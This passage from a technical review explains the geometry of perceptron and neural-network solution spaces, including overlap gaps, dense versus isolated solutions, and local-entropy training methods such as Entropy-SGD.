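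The limit comes from local stability instead. Here a set of chains is locally stable if no barrier keeps a local search out of it. Once the no-memory chains lose this stability, a search that starts from a random configuration can no longer reach them, although they still exist. Barbier tested this with a Monte Carlo algorithm that targets the ends of the chains by penalising weighted sums according to -ln G(w) instead of only counting violations. The algorithm found solutions up to roughly the predicted limit, α ≈ 0.74 at K = 1.

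### When the chains disappear

Other chains can be more numerous than no-memory chains. *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (Barbier, 2026) therefore leaves the overlaps free at 200 points along the chain and keeps the no-memory assumption only for the 700 links between each point and the next. As α increases, distant links become more alike than the assumption allows, and at some density the equations no longer have a solution. Barbier located this density by fitting a power law to the growing correlation between links. The last column of the table gives the proved capacity.

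| K | Chains disappear at α | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.82 |
| 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.92 |

Barbier takes the second column to be the limit of easy training. For K = 1, simulations support this claim up to 0.74. Between 0.74 and 0.98, the claim rests on the calculation, which replaces the average of the logarithm with the logarithm of the average. Barbier justifies this substitution with the finding that links far apart in a chain have zero overlap.

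"Connected" also has a weaker meaning here than in the theorem about the spanning cluster. The calculation takes N to infinity before shrinking the steps, so each step still changes a small fraction of all the weights. In a network with a million weights, a step at m = 0.9995 changes 250 of them. The calculation does not establish whether the same step could be made by changing one weight at a time, passing only through solutions.

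Barbier also compared the result with an earlier criterion based only on whether the strictest solutions have other solutions at every distance. The two nearly agree at low α and small K. For larger values, the distance criterion predicts a wider range of easy training, because solutions can exist at every distance without any path between them, as in the two squares.

### The overlap gap property

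In its simplest form, the overlap gap property means that no two solutions have an overlap in some intermediate range, so any two are either close together or far apart. Proving that an algorithm fails requires a version that also covers pairs of solutions to two different but related sets of patterns.

Suppose that no such pair has an overlap between 0.6 and 0.8, and that solutions to unrelated sets of patterns always have an overlap below 0.6. We run an algorithm on one set, then replace the patterns with new ones in many small steps, running the algorithm again after each. The overlap between the first output and the latest one starts at 1 and ends below 0.6. If a small change in the patterns changes the output only slightly, the overlap must fall between 0.6 and 0.8 at some step, so the algorithm must fail to produce a solution at some step.

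The argument rules out stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly. These include polynomials of low degree in the pattern entries and many gradient and message-passing methods run for a limited number of steps. Variants that use several solutions, or a branching tree of them, rule out algorithms over a wider range of densities. Related arguments apply to online algorithms, which make irrevocable decisions as the data arrive.

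For the symmetric perceptron at low density, the result is almost sharp. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, proved that an overlap gap rules out stable algorithms when K is below a constant times √(α/ln(1/α)). Bansal and Spencer's algorithm works when K is above another constant times √α. Ignoring constants, the bounds differ by a factor of √ln(1/α), which is 2.1 at α = 0.01. The entropy curves around the strictest solutions also lose their gap on a scale of the same form as the lower bound.

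Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) used the branching version in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* to find exact limits for a class of algorithms that includes gradient methods and approximate message passing. Their perceptron result requires an energy that depends continuously on each weighted sum, so it doesn't directly cover the count of errors, which jumps by one at the decision boundary.

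A problem with an overlap gap can still be easy for some algorithms. Stojnic (2025) notes in *Binary perceptron computational gap* that finding a shortest path is easy even though it has an overlap gap in some random settings. Gaussian elimination can also solve systems of random linear equations when their solutions are all far apart.

### Why stable algorithms miss the typical solutions

Even if nearly all solutions are isolated, an algorithm might still be able to find one of them. El Alaoui and Gamarnik had shown that no stable algorithm can sample the solutions of the symmetric perceptron even approximately uniformly, but some special isolated solutions could still have been easy to find. In 2026, Gong and colleagues largely ruled this out for Gaussian patterns.

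Their test of stability mixes the pattern matrix G with a fresh one, G′:

√(1 - η) G + √η G′

The share η goes to zero, but more slowly than ln N/N, which is about 0.000014 for a million weights. With probability tending to 1, a stable algorithm's output then changes in only a vanishing fraction of the weights. Gong and colleagues proved that, in the limit of large N, such an algorithm has a probability of at most (3√17 - 9)/4, or about 0.842, of finding a solution with no other solution within a distance of a fixed fraction of N.

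To sketch the proof, let S be the probability that the algorithm finds an isolated solution. If we draw a small ball around the algorithm's output and then change the patterns slightly, the new output stays inside the ball. When the new output is an isolated solution, the ball can't contain any other solution, so with probability about S it contains exactly one solution to the changed problem.

But an isolated solution is fragile. Since reversing any single weight must violate some pattern, at least one weighted sum is extremely close to the boundary. After the small change in the patterns, no configuration in the ball remains a solution with probability much above one half. This makes it possible to split the ball into two parts that both have a fair chance of containing a solution, with the product of the two chances at least 2S²/9. Configurations close to each other tend to succeed or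 fail together, so by Pitt's correlation inequality the chance that both parts contain a solution is at least this product. In that case the ball has at least two solutions, which happens with probability at most 1 - S. Hence

2S²/9 ≤ 1 - S

and the largest S that satisfies this is 0.842.

A second theorem, more relevant to successful algorithms, shows that if a stable algorithm finds a solution with probability tending to 1, the probability that this solution is isolated tends to 0. Since Gong and Li proved that almost all solutions are isolated, every reliable stable algorithm for the ordinary perceptron with Gaussian patterns must output atypical solutions, at any density where it works. This includes Kim and Roche's majority-vote method, which is provably stable. Gong and colleagues expect the same of the newer methods with guarantees, but have not proved it.

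This confirms half of the explanation that physicists proposed in 2015, that algorithms avoid typical solutions. It doesn't confirm the other half, that they end up in dense regions, because a solution with just one neighbour within the specified distance counts as not isolated, while a dense region requires exponentially many.

The theorem also does not rule out a stable algorithm that finds isolated solutions half of the time. If a common conjecture about low-degree polynomials holds, finding isolated solutions reliably takes time nearly exponential in N, which is hardly faster than guessing.

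### Does the dense region break apart at α ≈ 0.77?

For the ordinary perceptron, nobody has proved where the connected structures disappear. Zecchina and Perrupato state the leading conjecture, which is that the densest clusters are all connected below α ≈ 0.77 and break into separate pieces above it. The break-up would create an overlap gap and make learning hard even for the best algorithms, although exponentially many solutions remain until α reaches 0.833.

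The number is the density at which the local entropy around the references with the most neighbours stops rising steadily with distance. A steady rise is a stronger requirement than having solutions at every distance, but it still concerns only how many solutions there are. Nobody has shown that a steady rise implies a connected path, or that a dip prevents one.

The densities that practical algorithms reach make the conjecture plausible. SBPI works up to about 0.69, but Stojnic gives 0.75 to 0.77 for the best algorithms. These figures come from experiments on finite networks, and a method that works at a given density may fail at the same density when N is larger.

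Proven guarantees are getting closer to what practical methods achieve. In *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, Jo and Lee (2026) studied algorithms that see all the patterns' entries for one weight and permanently choose its sign before seeing the entries for the next. At zero margin, such an algorithm succeeds at every α below 0.32747, with a number of operations proportional to the number of weights times the number of patterns. For a million weights, this is about 327,000 random labels, compared with 100,000 for the best earlier guarantee. They also determined the exact density above which no algorithm of this kind succeeds reliably. Practical methods do better because they can revise their choices.

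Stojnic's paper estimates the gap between the storage capacity and the density that efficient algorithms can reach. It uses the lifted duality method that earlier placed the break-up between 0.77 and 0.78. At the method's second level, the critical density is 0.8331, which is the storage capacity. Higher levels give lower values, down to 0.7764 at the fifth, by which point successive values differ by only about 0.001. At these levels, one of the method's parameter sequences also stops decreasing in the usual order.

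Since the capacity is now proved to be 0.833, the lower number can't be the capacity. Stojnic interprets the lower number as the limit of efficient algorithms. For a network with a million weights, the gap between this limit and the capacity would then be about 57,000 patterns. In the related negative Hopfield model, a similar change of order occurs, and efficient algorithms come close to the corresponding value. The agreement with the break-up estimate is striking, but no theorem connects the parameters to an algorithm's running time.

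| α in the ordinary perceptron, zero margin | What it marks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.327 | An online algorithm succeeds below this density | Theorem |
| 0.69 to 0.77 | Highest densities that practical algorithms reach | Experiments on finite networks |
| 0.77 to 0.78 | The densest regions may break apart | Replica and lifted duality calculations |
| 0.776 | Possible limit of efficient algorithms | Numerical estimate and analogy |
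| 0.833 | No solutions exist above this density | Theorem |

Better algorithms may also shrink or close the gap below capacity, so *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* calls it an apparent gap.

Abbe and colleagues asked in 2021 whether the spanning cluster disappears at the same density where efficient algorithms stop working, and Gong and Li still listed the question as open in October 2026. Even at a moderate density such as α = 0.3, where an efficient algorithm provably finds solutions, nobody has proved that a connected cluster spans the cube.

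## Continuous weights, hidden layers and surplus parameters

A binary weight can only switch between +1 and -1, which is why a typical solution of the binary perceptron has no close neighbours. Most practical networks have real-valued weights that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. They also have hidden layers between input and output, and often far more weights than they need to fit their data. Physicists have recalculated the entropy curves for simple models with each of these features.

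### Volumes instead of counts

Real-valued solutions fill regions, so the partition function measures their volume instead of counting them. To keep the volume finite, the usual model fixes the sum of the squared weights at N, which puts every configuration on a sphere of radius √N. The overlap q and the distance d = (1 - q)/2 keep their definitions. A distance of d = 0.01 means one weight in a hundred has changed sign when the weights are binary, but on the sphere it means the whole weight vector has turned by 11.5 degrees, which changes each weight by roughly 0.2.

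When the entropy is the logarithm of a volume, its sign has no meaning by itself. The entropy can be negative even when there are plenty of solutions, and its value depends on the units of the weights. Halving the unit for all N weights multiplies the volume by 2^N and adds ln 2 to the entropy per weight.

Small neighbourhoods always have small volumes, whether or not they contain good solutions. The configurations with overlap q to a given reference form a smaller sphere of radius √(N(1 - q²)), whose volume grows roughly as the Nth power of its radius. Without any patterns, the entropy at distance d is therefore

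s_max(d) = ½ [1 + ln 2π + ln(4d(1 - d))]

which goes to minus infinity as d goes to zero. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, use this formula as the upper limit for their curves on the sphere.

| Distance d | Upper limit, binary weights | Upper limit, sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.419 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.908 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | -0.195 |
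| 0.001 | 0.008 | -1.342 |

The difference s(d) - s_max(d) measures how common solutions are at distance d. It is the logarithm of the fraction of configurations at that distance that are solutions, divided by N, so it is never positive. At d = 0.01, an entropy of -0.195 is approximately equal to s_max, which means that practically every configuration there is a solution. At d = 0.5, an entropy of +0.5 is higher, but with N = 1,000 it means that only one configuration in e^919 is a solution.

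The same small share of solutions can leave a solution isolated when weights are binary but not when they are real. With 1,000 binary weights and 500 random patterns, the annealed estimate is 0.04 solutions that differ from the reference solution in one weight. That is about one in 26,000 of the configurations at that distance, and there are only 1,000 of them, so probably none is a solution. With real weights on a sphere, the same share of a continuous region still has positive volume and so contains solutions. A gap with no solutions would have an entropy of minus infinity.

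### Weights with a few levels

Weights with several discrete levels lie between binary and real-valued weights. In *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision*, Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2016) studied a perceptron whose weights take the values 0, 1, …, L. Its inputs are 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold proportional to N. They meant the model to resemble biological synapses, which store between one and five bits each, according to estimates cited in the paper. The distance between two configurations is a quarter of the average squared difference between their weights. For weights of +1 and -1, this equals the usual d.

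With a typical solution as the reference, the curve looks like that of the binary perceptron. It is negative at short distances for every α above zero, whatever the number of levels. As with binary weights, this is because a single step could push many patterns over the boundary. Their number is of order √N/L, which still grows with the size of the network for any fixed L.

Baldassi and colleagues then gave more weight to references with many neighbours, as in the 2015 calculation for binary weights, and again found dense regions. In every case they tested, these regions existed up to at least 90 per cent of the capacity.

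High precision adds little to the capacity itself. When ones and zeros are equally common, the capacity is 0.59 for two levels and tends to 1 as the number of levels, L, grows. For L of 5 or more, a fit gives a capacity of about 1 - 0.5/L^0.85, which is 0.90 for eight levels (three bits) and 0.97 for 32 levels (five bits).

### Two-layer networks with threshold or ReLU units

Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina (2019), in *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks*, added a hidden layer. Their network, a tree committee machine, divides the N inputs into K separate groups, each of which feeds one hidden unit through its own N/K weights. The hidden units are either threshold units, which output the sign of their weighted sum, or rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the sum itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network outputs the sign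 of the total over all hidden units. In the ReLU version, half of the units' outputs are subtracted, since otherwise the total could never be negative. Only the weights between the inputs and the hidden units are learned, and the calculation assumes that K is large.

With binary weights, the capacity is 0.947 for threshold units and 0.904 for ReLUs, compared with 0.833 for the perceptron. Typical solutions are isolated in both the threshold and ReLU networks, but at α = 0.6 the range of short distances without other solutions is narrower for ReLUs.

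One can see why from how often a slight change in the weights changes the network's answer to a random pattern. Such a change can switch a threshold unit close to its boundary from -1 to +1, but it changes the output of a ReLU only a little.

| Network | Answers that change at d = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Perceptron | 6.4% |
| Many ReLUs | 7.6% |
| Many threshold units | 16% |

These figures follow from the correlation between the outputs of two configurations with overlap 0.98. At short distances, a ReLU network behaves almost like a perceptron, but a threshold network is much more fragile.

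This fragility also lets threshold networks store more labels. With real-valued weights, their capacity grows without limit as the number of hidden units K increases, in proportion to √ln K. The capacity of ReLU networks levels off at about 2.66 patterns per weight, according to a calculation with one step of replica symmetry breaking.

To find the dense regions, Baldassi and colleagues considered a large group of solutions that all have the same overlap with one another, and used the group's average in place of a fixed central reference. For both kinds of unit, and for both binary and real-valued weights, the normalised entropy approaches zero as the solutions in the group become very similar. Nearly every configuration in the region is then a solution, at least on a logarithmic scale. Near this limit, the ReLU curve is higher at low α, but the order reverses at higher α because the ReLU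 network is closer to its capacity.

Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina (2019), in *Shaping the learning landscape in neural networks around wide flat minima*, found such regions in committee machines with three threshold units and with many, but found none in the parity machine, which multiplies the signs of its hidden units instead of taking a majority vote. Flipping the sign of any one hidden unit reverses a parity machine's answer but often leaves a majority vote unchanged.

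### A non-convex problem on the sphere

The ordinary spherical perceptron is too simple to show most of these effects. The configurations that classify a given pattern correctly fill half of the sphere, and the solutions lie where the halves for all the patterns overlap. If two configurations classify a pattern correctly, so does every configuration on the shortest arc between them, which makes the set of solutions convex.

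Weakening the condition on each pattern changes this. In the negative-margin perceptron, the weighted sum divided by √N must be at least κ, where κ is a negative number such as -0.5. A pattern may therefore lie slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, and a "solution" is a configuration that meets this weaker condition for every pattern. Each pattern now removes a cap smaller than a hemisphere. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) illustrates how the remaining area can wrap around the caps and eventually break into separate pieces. Physicists also treat the caps as obstacles that a particle on the sphere has to avoid. *Structure of solutions to continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2025) points out that these obstacles have almost flat surfaces in high dimensions.

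The replica-symmetric capacity, as Malatesta derives it, is

α_c(κ) = 1 / [κ G(κ) + (1 + κ²) H(-κ)]

where G is the Gaussian density and H its tail probability, as before. At κ = 0 this gives the known value of 2. At κ = -0.5 it gives 4.77, but for negative margins the formula is only an upper limit, because replica symmetry fails before the capacity.

Baldassi and colleagues (2023) calculated entropy curves for this model and for its counterpart with binary weights. They used typical solutions as reference points, as well as typical members of the rarer set of solutions with a larger margin.

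With binary weights, typical solutions are isolated at every positive α, as they are at zero margin. With spherical weights, there is a positive volume of solutions at every distance from a typical solution, and if α is low enough, the entropy rises steadily with distance up to its peak. In both models, solutions with a larger margin have denser surroundings. At short distances, solutions with the largest possible margin have the densest surroundings, as in the ordinary binary perceptron.

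They also measured the curves around solutions that two algorithms found on the sphere, at κ = -0.5 and α = 1. Solutions from simulated annealing, a random search that slowly lowers the temperature, matched the theory for typical solutions. Solutions from an algorithm designed to seek dense regions had slightly more volume around them than the theory gives for solutions with the largest margin.

Both models also have what Baldassi and colleagues call the local-entropy transition, a value of α at which the dense region presumably breaks up. Above it, the entropy around the largest-margin solutions no longer rises steadily with distance. The two models differ most above this transition.

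| | Binary weights | Sphere, negative margin |
|---|---|---|
| Around a typical solution | No solutions at short distances | Solutions at every distance |
| Around a largest-margin solution | Dense region | Dense region |
| Tested algorithms beyond the break-up | Fail | Still find solutions, apparently almost up to capacity |

The break-up therefore can't be a general limit on learning. On the sphere, algorithms can use the less dense solutions that remain, whereas with binary weights the remaining solutions are isolated or in small groups. These tests used only 1,000 weights, and nobody knows the exact capacity for negative margins, so it is hard to say how close the algorithms came to it.

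At κ = -0.5, the calculated transition is at α ≈ 4.2. Baldassi and colleagues tested this by training perceptrons with 2,000 weights by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few patterns at a time. They measured the errors along the shortest arcs between pairs of solutions and found almost no errors at low α. A barrier appeared close to the predicted transition, and a peak of errors also formed in the middle of groups of three solutions. Curved paths without errors may still exist above the transition. The theoretical value is less reliable for more negative margins, where the effects of replica symmetry breaking are larger.

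### Why cross-entropy leads to wider regions

Counting errors treats all solutions alike, including those that barely satisfy many patterns. Most machine-learning classifiers instead minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for these models is

ℓ(x) = ln(1 + e^(-2γx)) / (2γ)

per pattern, where x is the amount by which the normalised weighted sum exceeds the required κ. For γ = 5, the loss is 0.064 at x = 0.01, 0.031 at x = 0.1 and 0.0007 at x = 0.5. The number of errors is zero in all three cases. Cross-entropy therefore keeps pushing patterns away from the boundary after the network has satisfied them, and most strongly those that are closest to it. The resulting solutions have more others around them, as solutions with a large margin do.

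The parameter γ sets how far the push extends. When γ is very large, the loss is close to zero as soon as a pattern is satisfied, so moving further barely reduces it. In practice the length of the weight vector plays the role of γ, but on the sphere that length is fixed, so γ has to be set separately.

Baldassi and colleagues tested this by using the minimum of the cross-entropy loss as the reference. At α = 3, κ = -0.5 and γ = 5, they calculated the entropy curve around this minimum, and it closely matched the curves around solutions that stochastic gradient descent had found with 1,000 weights. Their earlier work on committee machines had also found that minimising cross-entropy leads to wide regions. According to Malatesta's review, ReLUs and penalties on large weights also widen the regions, though as shown above, the advantage of ReLUs holds only at low α.

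### A star-shaped set of solutions

A set is star-shaped if it contains at least one point from which a straight path leads to every other point without leaving the set. Such points form the set's kernel. Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues found that the solutions of the negative-margin perceptron have this shape when α is low enough (*The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, 2023). On a sphere, the shortest arc serves as the straight path. They calculated the error along it by taking weighted averages of two solutions and rescaling them to length √N.

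This stretching causes the errors between typical solutions. Suppose κ = -0.5 and two solutions have an overlap of 0.28. Their average has only 0.8 times the required length. Some patterns have a weighted sum of almost exactly -0.5 in both solutions, and therefore also in the average. Stretching the average to full length turns -0.5 into -0.625, which violates the condition. At zero or positive margin, stretching never violates a condition that the average satisfies, which is another way to see why that problem is convex.

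A larger margin leaves room for the stretching. If both solutions keep every weighted sum above -0.4, the midpoint in this example still satisfies κ = -0.5. More generally, two solutions with margin k and overlap q are joined by an error-free arc if

k ≥ κ √((1 + q)/2)

If k is at least κ√q, every mixture of any number of such solutions is also free of errors. Annesi and colleagues call the region formed by these mixtures the geodesically convex component.

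The kernel requires a higher margin still. Start at a typical solution with margin κ and move a small fraction t of the way towards a solution with margin k, where p is the overlap between the two. The lowest weighted sums are then about (1 - t)κ + tk, and the length has shrunk by the factor 1 - t(1 - p). After stretching, the condition still holds if

k ≥ κp

and if it holds near the typical solution, it holds along the whole arc. At κ = -0.5 and α = 1, the replica calculation gives a threshold of k ≈ -0.171, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.34. Nearly every solution is connected by an error-free arc to any typical solution with at least this margin. Two typical solutions that have a barrier between them can therefore be joined by two arcs that meet in the kernel.

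A statement about nearly every solution doesn't cover exponentially rare ones, and some algorithms find exactly those. The classic perceptron algorithm changes the weights only when a pattern violates the condition. With small steps, it stops when many patterns barely satisfy the condition, so its solutions are less robust than typical ones. As α grew, these solutions were the first to lose their straight connection to the kernel. Typical solutions, found by simulated annealing, lost it close to the density where replica symmetry fails. Solutions from gradient descent with cross-entropy lost it last, near the local-entropy transition.

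Annesi and colleagues also ran gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, starting from pairs of typical solutions. The barrier between the two solutions in a pair disappeared within a few passes through the data. This is direct evidence that gradient descent on this loss moves the weights into the convex part of the solution set even after the network has satisfied every pattern.

For networks with hidden layers, the evidence is numerical and less specific. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, looked for paths in a tree committee machine by moving two copies of the network at once. They added an energy term that works like a one-way coupling field, resisting any move that takes the copies further apart than the smallest distance they have reached but not pulling them together. With many surplus weights, the low-loss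 region was flat and easy to sample. Near the point where the network can barely fit its data, the region had narrow spikes that trapped the sampler, and the paths between them were complicated.

A further difficulty with deep networks is that swapping hidden units within a layer changes the weights but not the function. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) reports evidence that, once such swaps are accounted for, some networks have straight low-loss paths to many other solutions.

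### Adding parameters to a random-feature network

In a perceptron, adding weights also adds inputs, so the task changes with the size of the network. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, separated network size from the task with a random-feature model. Its first layer takes a pattern of D numbers, computes N weighted sums of them with fixed random weights, and outputs the signs of the sums. The second layer is a binary perceptron with N learned weights that takes these signs as input. A teacher perceptron with D binary weights labels the original patterns. Increasing N while holding D and the number of patterns P fixed therefore makes the student network larger without changing the task.

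As N increases, α = P/N falls. The network first reaches the interpolation threshold, where solutions begin to exist. Typical solutions are isolated there and remain so however many weights one adds. The dense regions connect into one that extends over large distances only at a lower α. This is the same local-entropy transition, reached here by lowering α instead of raising it.

For two patterns per input dimension (P/D = 2), solutions exist below α ≈ 1.045, and the large dense region appears below α ≈ 0.906. With 1,000 patterns in 500 dimensions, these thresholds correspond to about 957 and 1,104 weights. A network with a number of weights between these two values can fit the data, but efficient algorithms apparently can't find a solution.

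To check this, Baldassi and colleagues ran four algorithms at P/D = 3, with D = 201. None found a solution before the network had enough weights to pass the local-entropy transition. Past the transition, simulated annealing found typical solutions in small networks but failed when the network and the data were scaled up together. The other three algorithms, which don't sample solutions uniformly, found solutions in dense regions.

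In this model, surplus parameters make training easy because a minority of accessible solutions appears alongside the isolated ones, which never disappear and always outnumber the others exponentially. This contradicts the common intuition that large networks are easy to train because bad solutions disappear and the problem becomes effectively convex. However, the persistence of isolated solutions depends on the model's binary weights, as the results on the sphere show.

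The thresholds were calculated with the replica method for random patterns and a teacher much simpler than the student. The link between a steadily rising entropy and a connected region is unproved here, as it is in the ordinary binary perceptron.

For real-valued weights, Baldassi and colleagues relied on experiments. They trained a committee machine with nine hidden units on 10,005 random patterns in 2,001 dimensions, again passing the patterns through a fixed random layer. Both algorithms they tried failed on most data sets when the network had fewer than about 3,600 weights. At about that size, gradient descent from different starting weights still ended at clearly different solutions. In a convex model, the solutions would shrink to a single point at the interpolation threshold, so Baldassi and colleagues concluded that solutions must already exist in smaller networks.

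The difference between solutions is weak evidence for this, because separate runs in a non-convex model could also end in different regions that are each about to vanish. The solutions also tolerated small random changes to their weights even close to the threshold, which adds support because solutions in a vanishing region would not. Networks with five hidden layers, trained on simplified images of handwritten digits, behaved the same way.

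## Training methods that seek dense regions

An entropy curve describes how the number of good configurations around a fixed reference changes with distance. A training method can use the same entropy to move the reference in small steps towards points with more good configurations nearby. Physicists tried this on the binary perceptron in 2015 and on deep networks in 2016.

### The local-entropy objective

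For real-valued weights w and a training loss L, define

F(w) = ln ∫ exp(-βL(w′) - (γ/2)|w - w′|²) dw′

The integral runs over all configurations w′. The first term in the exponent gives more weight to configurations with low loss, and the second, which is the squared-distance form of the coupling field, gives more weight to those near w. F(w) is therefore large if many low-loss configurations lie within about 1/√γ of w in each direction. Training maximises F instead of minimising L.

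The reference w appears only in the distance term, whose derivative with respect to w is γ(w′ - w). Differentiating the logarithm also divides by the integral, which turns the exponential into a probability distribution over w′. The result is

∇F = γ(⟨w′⟩ - w)

where ⟨w′⟩ is the average over that distribution. To increase F, one moves w towards the average of the good configurations nearby. This requires samples of w′ but not the value of the integral.

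Take a network with a single weight, β = 1 and γ = 0.1. Near a minimum with loss L_0 and curvature c, the loss is L_0 plus c/2 times the squared distance from the minimum. The integral is then Gaussian, and with w at the minimum the cost is

-F = L_0 + ½ ln(c + γ)

apart from a constant. A minimum with loss 0 and curvature 100 costs 2.30. One with loss 0.5 and curvature 1 costs only 0.55, so the wider minimum wins despite its higher loss. If w lies between the two, one unit from each, the wide valley has about 85 per cent of the probability, and the gradient points towards it. In a network with many weights, every direction contributes a logarithm of this kind, and small differences in curvature can add up.

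The objective is also smoother than the loss. In a valley with curvature c, the curvature of -F is cγ/(c + γ), which is always less than γ. Both valleys in the example therefore have a curvature of about 0.1 in -F.

### Why γ rises during training

The choice of γ decides which minimum wins.

| γ | Cost of the sharp minimum (loss 0) | Cost of the wide minimum (loss 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.55 |
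| 10 | 2.35 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| 1,000 | 3.50 | 3.95 |

Both values rise with γ because a larger γ includes less volume around any configuration, so only the difference between them matters. This difference changes sign at γ ≈ 57. As γ → ∞, F depends only on the loss at w.

Keeping γ small throughout has a different drawback, because the best w is then the centre of a large region and its own loss may not be especially low. In *Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) calculated how often the best reference in the binary perceptron misclassifies a pattern. They found that this error rate falls exponentially to zero as the field draws the surrounding solutions closer.

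Training therefore starts with a small γ, which leads w to a wide region, and then gradually raises γ so that w settles on a low-loss point inside it. Physicists call this increase scoping or focusing. By the end, the sharp minimum has the higher F, but w no longer moves to it because, at γ = 1,000, the distance term confines w′ to within about 0.03 of w.

### Entropy-driven Monte Carlo

Baldassi and colleagues outlined the first method of this kind, Entropy-driven Monte Carlo, in their 2015 paper on dense regions. It starts from a random binary reference and runs belief propagation with a coupling field towards it to estimate F. It then flips one randomly chosen weight of the reference, estimates F again, and keeps the change only if F has risen. The number of errors does not affect this decision. A more general version sometimes accepts a fall in F, but this was rarely necessary. When no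 single change raises F, the method strengthens the field and continues. It stops once the reference is a solution.

In the main tests, the field rose in six stages from 0.42 to 1.47. Without any patterns, the weakest field would hold configurations at a distance of 0.3 from the reference, and the strongest would hold them at 0.05.

The first paper reported success up to at least α ≈ 0.65, with a running time that grows almost linearly with N. Baldassi and colleagues took more detailed measurements in a follow-up, using networks with 201 to 1,601 weights and 100 pattern sets for each size. Training found a solution every time, but the number of steps grew like N^1.23 at α = 0.3 and like N^1.74 at α = 0.6.

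The baseline was simulated annealing to minimize the number of errors. At α = 0.3, the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with the number of weights. For 1,601 weights, the fitted curves give about 7 billion steps for simulated annealing and 4,700 for the entropic search. At α = 0.6, simulated annealing could not reliably solve networks with 201 weights and solved none with 401.

Comparing step counts makes the entropic search look more efficient than it is, because each of its steps includes a run of belief propagation, which takes on the order of N² operations. The total work at α = 0.3 therefore grows roughly as N^3.2. Baldassi and colleagues acknowledged that an older heuristic, reinforced belief propagation, was much faster in absolute terms.

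The method also depends on belief propagation converging. It often failed to converge on hard instances of random satisfiability, a problem in which every logical clause involves only a few variables. Baldassi and colleagues handled this by averaging the unconverged estimates, and they reversed many variables at once to save time. With these changes, the search still solved many hard instances. The perceptron has a different problem above α ≈ 0.75, where raising the field skips some distances.

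### Copies that attract one another

Belief propagation can estimate local entropy only in fairly simple networks. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues, 2016) avoids this estimate by giving each reference w a probability proportional to e^(yF(w)). Like the exponent in the theory of dense regions, y favours references with many solutions nearby. If y is a whole number, e^(yF) is a product of y identical integrals, so it describes y copies of the network, w_1 to w_y, all tied to the same reference.

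The reference can then drop out of the problem. With w̄ as the average of the copies,

Σ_a |w - w_a|² = y|w - w̄|² + Σ_a |w_a - w̄|²

Only the first term on the right contains w, and integrating over w turns it into a constant. For β = 1, this leaves an ordinary training problem with the loss

Σ_a L(w_a) + (γ/2) Σ_a |w_a - w̄|²

Each copy moves down its own loss while a coupling term of strength γ pulls it towards the average of all the copies. Several copies can stay at low loss some distance apart in a wide valley, but not in a narrow one.

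This preference requires noise, because the combined loss is lowest when all the copies sit at the single best minimum, however narrow it is. Without noise to keep them apart, the copies could collapse onto a narrow minimum.

Baldassi and colleagues first added the attraction to simulated annealing. With three copies of a perceptron at α = 0.3, the number of steps grew roughly as N^1.7, where N is the number of weights, while without the attraction it grew exponentially. For 6,401 weights, the fitted curves give about 400,000 steps with the attraction and 3 billion without it. The curves are based on only ten pattern sets per size, but the gap is far larger than any plausible error in the fit.

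They also trained a committee machine with 321 inputs, five hidden threshold units and 1,605 binary weights. Gradient descent can't change a binary weight gradually, so they stored a real number for each weight and used its sign as the weight. A single network learned random labels up to α = 0.3, or about 480 patterns, while seven coupled copies reached almost 0.6. At α = 0.6, the coupled copies solved five of the ten pattern sets, and the average training error was 0.07 per cent. This method requires training seven networks instead of one, although the coupled copies generally needed fewer passes through the data.

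Message passing can represent the copies with less computation if they all behave alike, because one extra message per weight can then represent the other y - 1 copies. The resulting algorithm, focusing belief propagation, closely resembles reinforced belief propagation, which strengthens each weight's current bias toward one sign until every weight's sign is fixed. This similarity partly explained why the older heuristic works. On the same committee machine, focusing belief propagation found dense regions up to nearly α = 0.6, about the same limit as for gradient descent.

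A very similar method already existed for deep networks. Sixin Zhang, Anna Choromanska and Yann LeCun had proposed Elastic Averaging SGD (stochastic gradient descent) to train copies of a network on several machines with little communication. They did not base it on a theory of dense regions.

### Entropy-SGD

Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, adapted the objective to a single deep network. They estimated ⟨w′⟩ with a short random walk before every update:

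1. Set a temporary copy w′ and a running average μ equal to the current weights w.
2. On a small batch of training examples, move w′ by -η′[∇L(w′) + γ(w′ - w)] and add a little Gaussian noise.
3. Replace μ with 0.25μ + 0.75w′.
4. After L rounds of steps 2 and 3, with L between 5 and 20, replace w with w - η(w - μ).

Here η and η′ are step sizes. The exact gradient would also multiply the last step by γ. Chaudhari and colleagues left this factor out because γ changes during training and would otherwise interfere with the schedule for η.

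The estimate of ⟨w′⟩ is crude. With L = 5, the last two positions of w′ make up 94 per cent of μ, so μ is close to where five steps of slightly restrained gradient descent end. The added noise is also very weak. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima*, a later comparison of these methods by Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020), relates the noise strength ε to β by ε = √(2/β), so the usual setting of ε = 10^-4 corresponds to β = 200 million.

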